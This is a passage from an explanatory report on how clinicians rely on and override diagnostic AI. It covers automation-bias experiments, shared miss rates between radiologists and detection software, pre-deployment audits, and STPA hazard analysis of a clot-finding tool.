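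The physicians were asked whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, and 29% of the safe ones. The nurse's scripted attempts to change their minds succeeded only 5% of the time.

These physicians had good reason to be wary, because the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the AI prospectively. They also worked without time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have raised the stopping rate. Usable eye-tracking data from 19 physicians showed that they looked more often at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more often at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised implausible doses on sight rather than by checking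 the patient again. A dose that is wrong for one patient but ordinary for others would be harder to catch that way.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six experiments with more than 300 clinicians who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. In each, the clinician gave a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time, and then gave a final diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. Those whose first diagnosis was right usually resisted wrong advice. In most of the experiments, though not with the spinal X-rays, those whose first diagnosis was wrong also tended to ignore advice that would have corrected them. The researchers conclude that under-reliance was the larger problem.

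The order of work may explain part of this. A clinician who has already committed to a diagnosis has a reason to defend it, whereas a radiologist using the clot finder sees the flag first. Specialists working on familiar images may also trust their own reading more. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, cited in the nurse-dominant pilot as a contrast to its own result, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI when classifying images.

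Cabitza and colleagues also report that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of all cases. This figure needs careful interpretation because, when the clinician and the AI both start out right, the researchers count the case as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence then rises. A clinician who is already certain, and correctly stays so, therefore lowers the score.

### The effect on average accuracy

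Corrections often outnumber harmful reversals. In the dermatology study, physicians made about 149 corrections and 31 new errors per 1,000 decisions, or nearly five corrections for each new error. This net benefit does not remove the path to harm, because the errors affect different patients from the corrections. But a safeguard that makes physicians ignore the software could prevent more corrections than errors.

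The benefit of giving physicians a language model varies between trials, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

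In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled results and also found that assisted clinicians did better on average on several diagnostic outcomes. However, *AI Consilium* points to a substantial risk of bias, including from disappointing results going unpublished. Wang and colleagues found that clinical documentation was better with assistance but had factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36%.

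Clinicians with AI often do worse than the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) tested a system for rare diseases on a chain of tasks. Unaided physicians completed the whole chain correctly in 0.8% of cases, physicians with the system in 10.0%, and the system alone in 21.3%. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. The dermatology study's figures imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of decisions, while the physicians who used it reached 82.6%. The physicians lost some accuracy by following wrong answers from CORA, but considerably more by keeping 61 of their own wrong answers when CORA was right.

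An analyst who counts only the errors that AI introduces will overstate the case for removing it, because working without AI can also harm patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which rates the potential harm of medical advice from language models, included a control in which nobody did anything for the patient. This control produced more potential harm than any model tested. It is a weak comparison, though, because a real alternative to AI would be a clinician working unaided.

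### From the laboratory to the hospital

The frequency and origin of errors differ widely between experiments, and so do the comparisons.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammography | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Planted | Correct advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Working model | Own earlier estimate |
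| Qazi and colleagues, written cases | 50% in the group with errors | Planted | Correct advice |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | About 12.5% | Working model | Own earlier answer |
| Vinas and colleagues, patient labels | Labels carried no information | Planted | The drug's true effect |
| Festor and colleagues, intensive care | 33% | Planted | Safe advice |
| Cabitza and colleagues, six tasks | About 20% | Simulated AI | Own earlier diagnosis |

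Researchers plant many errors because a realistic error rate would give them too few to study. The invented clot finder is wrong on 5.5% of scans, so an experiment with 100 scans would contain only five or six errors. A high error rate inflates any result expressed as a share of all decisions, but it may lower the chance that a clinician follows a given error. Someone who notices one bad recommendation among the first three will probably examine the next more closely, whereas a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct outputs may have stopped checking. The experiments therefore probably understate the chance that a clinician follows a given error in routine work.

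Researchers can also plant errors in easy cases, where clinicians have a good chance of catching them, whereas real models tend to fail on hard cases. In the dermatology study, the physicians' first answers were right in about 73% of the decisions where CORA was right but only 52% of those where it was wrong. An analyst who combines the software's real error rate with clinicians' accuracy on ordinary cases will therefore overestimate how often clinicians will be right when the software is wrong.

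Most of these experiments present a wrong answer that the clinician can accept or reject. They provide much less information about errors of omission. *First, do NOHARM* found that omissions accounted for most of the potential harm from language models' advice, so the experiments mostly test the less common kind of error. They provide hardly any figures on radiologists who skim scans the AI did not flag. Studies in which radiotherapy staff look for mistakes in treatment plans come closer to that task.

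Written cases and single images leave out information that could help a clinician catch an error, such as earlier scans, laboratory results or the patient's own account. They also leave out interruptions, waiting patients and the fatigue of a long shift, which could make errors harder to catch. Participants may be more careful because they know their answers are being recorded, or less careful because they know no patient will be harmed. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that their participants may have worked less diligently than in routine practice. No experiment described here measures the net effect of these influences.

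A session of about an hour cannot show how clinicians' checking changes over months of use, and the best-known evidence on long exposure, from colonoscopy, concerns loss of skill rather than checking. Models also change faster than researchers publish. The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, and CORA's answers in the physician study came from Llama-4 Scout, both older than models now in use. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial by the Pakistani trial's team, used ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers again wrote the errors into its advice, and both groups of physicians received them. A newer model probably makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be more convincing, so the chance that a clinician follows an error may not fall in proportion to the number of errors.

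An analyst can still use these results to test a range. Suppose a radiologist working alone would correctly clear 40 of the clot finder's 45 false flags, but with the AI abandons between 22% and 49% of those correct readings, as in the dermatology study. Adding the five flags the radiologist would have got wrong anyway, between 14 and 25 of the 45 would become wrong reports. Dermatology questions are a poor substitute for CT scans, so the true figure could lie outside that range. If the harm path looks unacceptable even at 14, the hospital has reason to add a safeguard without waiting for a better estimate. If the decision depends on whether the number is 14 or 25, the hospital needs to measure how often its own radiologists follow false flags.

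## How much protection a clinician's check gives

A manufacturer records its hazard analysis in a risk file. For a product like the clot finder, the file will probably name the radiologist's review as the safeguard against a missed clot, and an analyst who scores that review as a strong check in an FMEA follows the same reasoning. The claim rests on four assumptions:

- The radiologist actually examines the scan.
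- The radiologist has enough time and information to judge it.
- The radiologist can tell a correct output from a wrong one.
- The radiologist's errors are independent of the software's, so a clot that the AI has missed is no more likely to escape the radiologist than any other clot.

All four can fail. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. Some physicians may have skimmed the drafts, and others may have read them carefully without recognising the errors.

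A hospital can observe whether its radiologists examine scans, time them to see whether they have long enough, and test them on scans with known results to see whether they can recognise clots. The independence of the radiologist's errors from the AI's matters most, because testing either one alone gives no information about it. Suppose the AI and an unaided radiologist each miss 100 of 1,000 scans that contain a clot. The radiologist can catch all of the AI's misses if the two miss entirely different scans, but none if they miss the same 100. In both cases, the radiologist is equally skilled and attentive, and finds 90% of the clots unaided.

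### Counting the missed clots

The chance that a clot goes unreported depends on how the radiologist performs when the AI misses it and when the AI flags it. In the formula below, the vertical bar means "given that":

P(miss) = P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses | AI misses) + P(AI flags) × P(clinician misses | AI flags)

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses this formula to analyse software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The formula makes no assumption about how the software influences the reader. The table applies it to the 1,000 scans with a clot, using a new set of invented figures. Each row adds one departure from the risk file's assumptions.

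| What happens | Calculation | Clots missed |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist errs independently of the AI and accepts every correct flag | 100 × 10% | 10 |
| The AI's misses are hard cases, which an unaided radiologist would miss 30% of the time | 100 × 30% | 30 |
| The absence of a flag raises that to 40% | 100 × 40% | 40 |
| The radiologist also dismisses 2% of the 900 correct flags | 40 + 900 × 2% | 58 |

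The AI still helps. Without it, a radiologist would miss 100 clots, 70 of them on scans that the AI flags. The flags reduce those 70 misses to 18, but the absence of a flag leads the radiologist to miss ten more clots on the other scans, so the AI prevents 42 misses overall. The radiologist would have to miss 82% of the unflagged clots before the AI caused as many misses as it prevented.

The safeguard is nevertheless much weaker than stated in the risk file. It catches 60 of the AI's 100 misses instead of 90, and total missed clots are nearly six times the expected ten. If one in four patients with an untreated clot comes to serious harm, as assumed earlier, the file's figures imply two or three such patients per 1,000 with a clot, but the hospital will see 14 or 15. The radiologists who signed the reports may be blamed for all of these cases.

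Over-reliance accounts for only ten of the 48 unexpected misses. Shared difficulty accounts for 20, and under-reliance (dismissed flags) for 18. A hospital that eliminated over-reliance would still miss 48 clots. To miss fewer, it would need software that finds the clots radiologists find hard to detect, or fewer false flags, so that radiologists have less reason to dismiss true ones.

### Why people and software miss the same cases

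Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which researchers put 27 such versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is shared difficulty, meaning that some inputs are hard for every version. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues describe an early theoretical result that, under plausible assumptions, even versions developed truly independently should not be expected to fail independently.

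Strigini and colleagues apply this reasoning to a human reader and a detection tool. Suppose the two examine each scan separately, so that neither influences the other. Each scan still has some probability of defeating the tool and some probability of defeating the reader. Averaged over all scans:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together from scan to scan. It is positive if scans that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for the clinician too, and negative if they tend to be easy for the clinician.

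For example, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 scans are difficult because the clot is small or the image is blurred. The AI misses 60 of these and 40 of the 800 easy ones. The unaided radiologist misses half of the difficult scans and none of the easy ones. Without knowing what the AI found, the radiologist will miss about 30 of the 60 difficult scans that the AI missed. About 30 of the 1,000 scans are therefore missed by both, a probability of 0.03. Each misses 100 scans overall, so the product of their miss rates is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Shared difficulty therefore adds 0.02, which triples the number of shared misses even without any over-reliance.

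Researchers studying human–AI decisions nevertheless often assume independence, according to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), which considers the assumption most plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are few and random. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a weaker assumption, independence given the case, as an idealised one in which neither side sees the other's output. The 30 shared misses above could occur even under this weaker assumption.

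Clinicians, like analysts, can mistakenly treat agreement with an AI as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who does this and so counts overlapping evidence twice. A radiologist who finds nothing on a scan the AI didn't flag may feel doubly reassured, although together they miss three times as many clots as they would if their errors were independent.

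Evidence from real CT scans suggests that radiologists and embolism-detection software have trouble with similar clots. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, ran a commercial AI on 3,316 scans that radiologists had already reported without it. Of the 717 patients with an embolism, the radiologists had missed 60 and the AI missed 23. All 23 of the AI's misses and 58 of the radiologists' 60 were in the smaller segmental or subsegmental arteries. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA* also found that an AI missed more clots in smaller, more distal branches.

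However, Langius-Wiffen and colleagues re-read only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. They assumed that the 2,588 scans both had called clear were truly clear, so they could not detect a shared miss. This did not affect their comparison of the AI with the radiologists, but it matters for a hazard analysis. If one in 100 of those scans contained a clot, there would be about 26 shared misses. The AI would then have missed 49 clots, and the radiologists would have caught 23 of them, which is 47% instead of 100%.

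Human and AI errors differ in some respects. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers on which AI and human readers disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. The sample excluded cancers that both missed, so it can't show how much the errors overlap. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists missed in a programme where two radiologists read every mammogram. Amoei and colleagues cite this work as evidence that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

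### Telling shared difficulty from over-reliance

A high miss rate among clinicians on cases that the AI missed doesn't prove over-reliance, because those cases may simply be hard. To separate the two causes, researchers need to know how often clinicians miss the same cases without the AI.

A British trial of a mammography tool provides this comparison. Fifty readers, mostly radiologists and radiographers, examined 180 cases both with and without the tool's marks. Sixty of the cases contained cancer, and the tool missed 15 of these. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, found that unaided readers failed to recall the patient in 57% of readings for cancers the tool missed, compared with 14% for cancers it marked. Reader and tool both missed the cancer in 14.3% of unaided readings of the cancer cases. If their misses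 were independent, the figure would be about 6.2%, so shared difficulty added about 8 percentage points, four times as much as in the clot example.

When the same readers saw the tool's output, the figures were 59% and 12%, and neither change was statistically significant. Shared difficulty therefore accounted for almost all of the large gap between the two groups of cancers. An analyst who had data only from readings with the tool could easily have attributed the gap to over-reliance.

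The trial included only a handful of cancers that the tool had left unmarked. Strigini's group ran a further experiment to better estimate how often readers miss a cancer when the tool has missed it. The experiment is reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). The researchers gave 20 readers from the trial 60 new cases with the tool's output. Half contained cancer. The tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine with no mark and placing marks in the wrong area on the other 11. The researchers did not tell the readers that the tool would do so much worse than it had in the trial.

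The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers then gave the same cases to 19 other readers, who worked without the tool, to find out whether the cases were unusually hard. These readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Share of cancers missed | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: tool marked the cancer | 14% | 12% |
| Trial: tool missed the cancer | 57% | 59% |
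| 2004 experiment: tool marked the cancer | 10% | 19% |
| 2004 experiment: tool marked only the wrong area | 34% | 47% |
| 2004 experiment: tool placed no mark | 54% | 79% |

Six of the cancers in the experiment were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers with the tool missed 67% of the cancers it had not marked, while readers without the tool missed 46% of them, still a gap of 21 points. But the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and those with the tool also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the gap may reflect differences between the readers.

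The readers also had good reason to trust a missing mark. The tool placed false marks on most normal cases, so a missing mark was fairly good evidence that a case was normal. It had also detected most cancers in the trial. Ten of the 20 readers completed a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those ten thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. The experiment shows what can happen when a trusted tool suddenly gets worse, and it probably overstates the effect of a missing mark in ordinary use. The ten-point effect assumed for the clot finder falls between the two-point effect in the trial and the 21-point effect in the experiment.

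Readers who miss a cancer the software did not mark may have searched less, or they may have seen the abnormality and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues watched readers at work and saw some treat a missing mark as evidence against recalling a patient. They found no evidence that readers paid less attention. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) adds that readers may need stronger evidence to act on a doubtful sign when it is unmarked. A clinic can recall only so many patients, so readers who recall more marked cases may compensate by recalling fewer unmarked ones. Telling readers to search every image would not help someone who has seen the abnormality and dismissed it.

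The same paper suggests that readers dismiss correct marks because seeing a true mark among several obviously false ones may lead them to conclude that all the marks on that case are meaningless.

Average results can conceal these effects. The trial found no significant overall change in how many cancers readers recalled, but *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) found gains and losses that offset each other. With the tool, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal cases recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers chose the cutoffs for these groups after examining the data, and six readers are very few, so other studies need to confirm the result.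 If it is correct, the tool weakened the check when the best readers examined the hardest cases, which is when a hospital would most depend on it.

### What a hospital can measure before deployment

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit for language models that a hospital could also use for the clot finder. Clinicians record their diagnoses without seeing the AI's output, and the hospital runs a fixed version of the AI on the same cases. Evaluators compare both sets of answers with a reference standard and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the AI wrong, and both wrong. Amoei and colleagues know of no published breakdown of this kind for a language model on a deploying hospital's own cases.

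In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or about 0.71% of cases, which is less than half the 1.5% in the example.

This audit covers the first two quantities in the table below. Measuring the others requires radiologists to work with the AI's output in front of them.

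| Quantity | Clot example | How to measure it before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI misses a clot | 10% | Run the AI on past scans with a reliable reference standard |
| How often an unaided radiologist misses the clots that the AI misses | 30% | Compare the AI's results with reports that radiologists wrote without it |
| How often a radiologist misses those clots after seeing no flag | 40% | Have radiologists read the scans with the AI's real output, including its misses |
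| How often a radiologist dismisses a correct flag | 2% | Use the same reading sessions |

The reference standard must include scans that both the AI and the radiologist called clear. Re-reading all of them would be expensive, but the hospital could re-read a random sample and check whether any of the other patients later returned with an embolism. For the reading sessions, each radiologist could read the same scans with and without the AI, in random order and several weeks apart. The mammography trial used a similar design, with a gap of at least a week.

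Shared misses are rare, so the hospital needs many scans to estimate how often they occur. If one scan in ten contains a clot and the AI misses one clot in ten, it takes 10,000 scans to find 100 AI misses. If an unaided radiologist misses 30 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% rate runs from about 22% to 40%. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject an AI when shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number independence predicts. They calculate that an AI and a radiologist whose errors are independent would pass that test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The threshold is therefore impractical for most hospitals. An estimate of how many patients the shared errors would harm, with its uncertainty, would be more useful for deciding whether to deploy the AI.

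An audit without interaction can also overstate how independent a language model will be in use, because the model may copy the clinician's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. If the model will see the clinician's notes in routine use, the hospital should test it with those notes.

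A hospital that uses results from elsewhere needs to adjust them for its own mix of cases. In an invented mammography example from Strigini and colleagues, readers using a tool miss 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. They miss 23.5% overall in a trial where one cancer in five is difficult, but 18.9% in a clinic where one in ten is. If the manufacturer reduces the tool's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of what they were, the clinic's miss rate falls only to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers whether or not the tool marks them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. A hospital choosing between two embolism-detection tools should therefore ask how many clots each one misses in the small peripheral arteries, where radiologists miss most of theirs.

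## System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a clinician working with AI

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can be used to find reasons why a radiologist might skim a scan or defer to an AI flag, and to turn those reasons into requirements. Naming the radiologist's review as a safeguard in a risk file leaves these reasons unidentified. STPA grew out of an accident model that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. In that model, people and machines act on a process and receive feedback about it, and they keep it safe only if their actions suit its actual state. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply the method.

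On this view, an accident can happen even when no component fails. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines once the spacecraft's legs touched the ground. The leg sensors normally gave false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Similarly, a patient with a clot may go home untreated even though the clot finder missed only the one clot in ten that its specification allows and the radiologist met the department's target for scans per shift.

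STPA has four steps. The analyst identifies losses and hazards, draws a control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out loss scenarios that would explain them.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the clot finder, the main loss is the death or serious injury of a patient. A hazard is again a dangerous state of the system, but in STPA it should also be something that designers or managers can influence. A hospital cannot control whether a patient has a stomach ulcer, but it has some control over whether the patient's record contains a false report of embolism. The clot finder has three main hazards:

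- H-1: The record holds a report of no embolism for a patient who has one.
- H-2: The record holds a report of embolism for a patient who does not have one.
- H-3: A scan that shows an embolism stays unread beyond the hospital's time limit.

Neither the AI nor the radiologist appears in these hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components or causes at this stage, because an analyst who does so may overlook other causes. They give "operator is distracted" as an example of a cause that analysts mistake for a hazard. H-1, for example, could also arise if someone filed a report under the wrong patient's name.

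The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that no patient with an embolism may have a report that rules one out. No hospital can guarantee that, so the analyst also writes constraints for what must happen once a hazard exists. If a report wrongly rules out an embolism, the hospital must detect the error and reach the patient in time to treat the clot.

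### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with the most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it controls. To find out what feedback a controller needs, the analyst identifies the information required to carry out each of its responsibilities.

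| Controller | Control action | What it needs to know | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging manager | Sets the number of scans per shift and the reading rules | Whether radiologists have time to read unflagged scans fully | Number of reports and time taken |
| Radiologist | Searches the scan and files a report | Whether the scan shows a clot, and how reliable the software is on such scans | The images and any flag; rarely the patient's later course |
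| Clot finder | Flags scans and reorders the list | Whether the scan shows a clot | The images |
| Ward doctor | Starts or withholds an anticoagulant | Whether the patient has a clot, and how certain the radiologist was | The report and the patient's condition |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure can alone expose a flaw. Here, the manager sees how fast radiologists work but not how many clots they miss, so a shift in which they skim scans looks productive. The diagram also shows control actions that people may not follow. If a rule requires radiologists to read every scan in full, the analyst still has to ask what happens when they don't.

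### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst checks each action against all of them.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The radiologist does not report an embolism when the scan shows a clot that the software has not flagged | H-1 |
| Provided | The radiologist reports an embolism when the flagged streak is contrast dye | H-2 |
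| Wrong time or order | The radiologist reports an embolism too late when the software has left the scan at the bottom of the list | H-3 |
| Wrong duration | The radiologist stops searching before reaching the artery that contains the clot | H-1 |

Wrong duration applies only to actions that continue over time, such as searching a scan. Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the action and the context. The context matters most for over-reliance, because the same action can be harmless on one scan and dangerous on another. The method also covers under-reliance, because a radiologist who fails to report an embolism that the software correctly flagged creates H-1 too.

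### Why an unsafe action can seem right

The last step is to explain why someone would take an unsafe action. The basic method gives analysts little help with human decisions, so France (2017), in a master's thesis at MIT, proposed an extension called Engineering for Humans. Analysts ask how the person chose the action, what the person believed about the system, and how they came to believe it, to understand why unsafe behaviour may have seemed appropriate at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to the pilots' control of the aircraft's pitch in the Air France 447 accident.

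*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), an earlier presentation by a General Motors and MIT team that included France, applies the questions to a driver who does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may be wrong about the state of the process, believing that the system is on when it has switched itself off; about its behaviour, expecting it to brake automatically; or about the environment, not realising that the obstacle is in the car's path. The analyst then asks how the false belief arose. For example, the driver may not have noticed the system switching off, or may have noticed but misunderstood.

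Even a driver whose beliefs are all correct may fail to brake, because they are still waiting for the computer to act or do not know that they can brake while it is on. Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes the way is clear from one who knows they are unsure, since the second may check. A radiologist who knows that the software has not assessed a scan properly is similar to the second driver.

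The team compared four levels of parking automation. From the lowest level to the highest, the unsafe control actions they identified for the computer rose from 5 to 28, while those for the driver stayed between 38 and 44. Automation therefore added ways for the computer to cause harm without removing many of the driver's. These counts do not measure risk, because they include common and rare actions alike.

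Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, used France's questions to study lorry drivers who ignored signs diverting them from closed port terminals. They object that people, unlike machines, do not choose actions by running an internal algorithm. People pursue several goals at once and learn by trial and error. A driver with a deadline may go to the terminal to see whether it is really closed, especially if the signs have been wrong before. Phillips and colleagues also found that answering any one of the three questions tended to answer the other two, so the questions are more useful as prompts than as separate categories.

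### An omission scenario and a commission scenario

In the omission scenario, the radiologist does not report an embolism when the scan shows a clot that the software has not flagged. Forty scans are waiting, and the manager counts reports per shift. The radiologist has got into the habit of reading flagged scans fully and skimming the rest. They believe that the arteries are clear, that the software rarely misses a clot and that this is an ordinary scan. In fact, the dye arrived late, and the software performs badly on scans where this happens.

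Nobody has told the radiologist about earlier misses, so nothing has corrected the belief that they are rare. The display makes matters worse. Suppose it shows the same blank space for a scan the software found clear, a scan too blurred for it to analyse well and a scan it never processed because a server was down. The radiologist reads all three blanks as "no clot". This leads to two requirements:

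- The software must display "not assessed" whenever it has not processed a scan, or when image quality falls outside the range in which the manufacturer has tested it.
- When a doctor diagnoses an embolism within 30 days of a report of none, the hospital must send the case to the radiologist who wrote the report.

A tester can check the first by submitting blurred, late-dye and damaged scans, and an auditor can check the second from hospital records. Neither will prevent a miss on a clear image that the radiologist skims for lack of time. To prevent that, the manager needs to measure how long a full reading takes and set the number of scans per shift accordingly.

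In the commission scenario, the radiologist reports an embolism when the flagged streak is contrast dye. The radiologist has doubts but believes that flags are nearly always right, although one in three is false in the earlier figures. Experience does little to correct this belief, because most patients who receive an anticoagulant by mistake do not bleed badly and nobody discovers that the report was wrong. The radiologist also assumes that the ward doctor will weigh the finding against the patient's risk of bleeding, while the ward doctor assumes that the radiologist is sure.

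The choice also depends on the reporting form. Suppose that it offers only "embolism" and "no embolism", that accepting a flag takes one click, and that rejecting it requires a typed explanation. A tired and doubtful radiologist will tend to accept. This again leads to two requirements:

- Rejecting a flag must take no more steps than accepting it.
- The form must offer "indeterminate" as a result and show the ward doctor that word along with the radiologist's recommended next test.

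The second requirement creates a new control action, which the analyst has to examine like the others. A radiologist might report "indeterminate" when the clot is clearly visible and so delay treatment. The hospital would need to monitor how often radiologists use the option.

Both scenarios concern what the radiologist knows and decides. A full analysis also covers cases where the right decision has no effect. For example, the radiologist might correct a wrong report the next morning, but the ward doctor might never open the new version.

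### When over-reliance is itself the hazard

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) analysed a clinician working with AI that helps to diagnose disease from medical data. They excluded data quality and algorithm failures to concentrate on the interaction. They started from five hazards: the clinician relies too heavily on the system, the clinician is biased against algorithms, explanations are inconsistent or unclear, communication breaks down, and the clinician's understanding does not match the system's output. From these they derived 12 unsafe control actions, 22 loss scenarios and six design guidelines.

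Hagiwara and colleagues' constraint for the first hazard is "Clinician must not rely too heavily on CADx system", where CADx stands for computer-aided diagnosis. "Too heavily" means more than is warranted, but the constraint does not specify how much reliance is warranted, so nobody can test whether a clinician complies. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it makes the definition circular, and "too heavily" has the same problem. The second constraint is that clinicians must avoid algorithm aversion. A clinician who is unsure about an output could breach the first constraint by accepting it and the second by rejecting it, and neither constraint helps the clinician choose.

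Hagiwara and colleagues derived the constraint by inverting the hazard, as the method prescribes. The problem is that their hazard describes the behaviour of one component, the clinician. That behaviour is a cause of wrong diagnoses, much as distraction is. They may have defined the hazard this way partly because they count an inaccurate diagnosis as a loss, which places the hazards one step earlier in the path to harm. In the clot finder analysis, the wrong report is the hazard, and over-reliance appears in the method's fourth step as one of several explanations for it.

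A constraint in the first step arguably only has to state a goal. Leveson and Thomas's example, that aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards, does not specify how to keep aircraft apart, but the standards do give distances that a controller can measure. Later steps can make a vague constraint more specific, and Hagiwara and colleagues' guidelines partly do this. They include providing clear information about the system's status and confidence, and a way to request further explanation. The guideline aimed most directly at over-reliance is to "promote calibrated trust and reflective decision-making", which they translate into reflection prompts and verification reminders. A tester can confirm that a reminder appears on the screen, but that does not show that clinicians verify anything as a result.

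A testable version would limit the effect of over-reliance. For clots the software misses, the hospital could require that radiologists' detection rate fall by no more than five percentage points when they see its output, compared with reading unaided. In the example from the previous section, radiologists found 70% of those clots unaided and 60% after seeing no flag, so that arrangement would fail. The requirement would also place the duty on the manufacturer and hospital, which can change the display or the workload, instead of on the clinician. Enforcing it would take a large test, because with only 100 missed clots a five-point fall could easily be due to chance.

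*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) treats over-reliance as a contributor to hazards, as Leveson and Thomas recommend. It combines STPA with SHARD, a method that uses guide words to search for deviations. It concludes that many risks arise from predictable and reasonable human behaviour at unsafe moments, and lists premature confirmation and over-reliance on automation among the recurring contributors. One resulting requirement is explicit acknowledgement of critical instructions to the patient before the next safety-critical step. A tester can check this easily, but people who confirm prematurely may also acknowledge an instruction without taking it in.

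### Disagreement between explanations as a warning

Image-classifying AI does not give reasons for its results, so researchers use separate explanation methods to estimate which parts of an image, or which visual concepts, influenced them. Different methods can produce different explanations for the same image. Hagiwara and colleagues also suggest that such differences indicate an ambiguous case, and that the software should then prompt the clinician to look more carefully.

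They tested the idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Two of the explanation methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, highlight regions of the image. The researchers measured how far the regions overlapped:

agreement = area that both methods highlight ÷ area that at least one highlights

The average was only 0.13, where 1 would mean identical regions. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare another pair of methods, which score the influence of concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. The average was 0.70, but some images scored below 0.50.

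Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement. Scores for the highlighted regions averaged 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so more than 80% of the images must have scored below 0.4. A warning set at that level would appear on most images, and clinicians would probably soon ignore it. The low scores may reflect the methods more than the images, since Grad-CAM tends to highlight broad patches and integrated gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels.

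In their illustration, the software confidently classifies an unusual mole as melanoma, and the clinician reviews it because the agreement score for the highlighted regions, 0.363, is "relatively low". But that score is nearly three times the average, so the two methods agreed unusually well on this image, and a warning for unusually low agreement would not have appeared.
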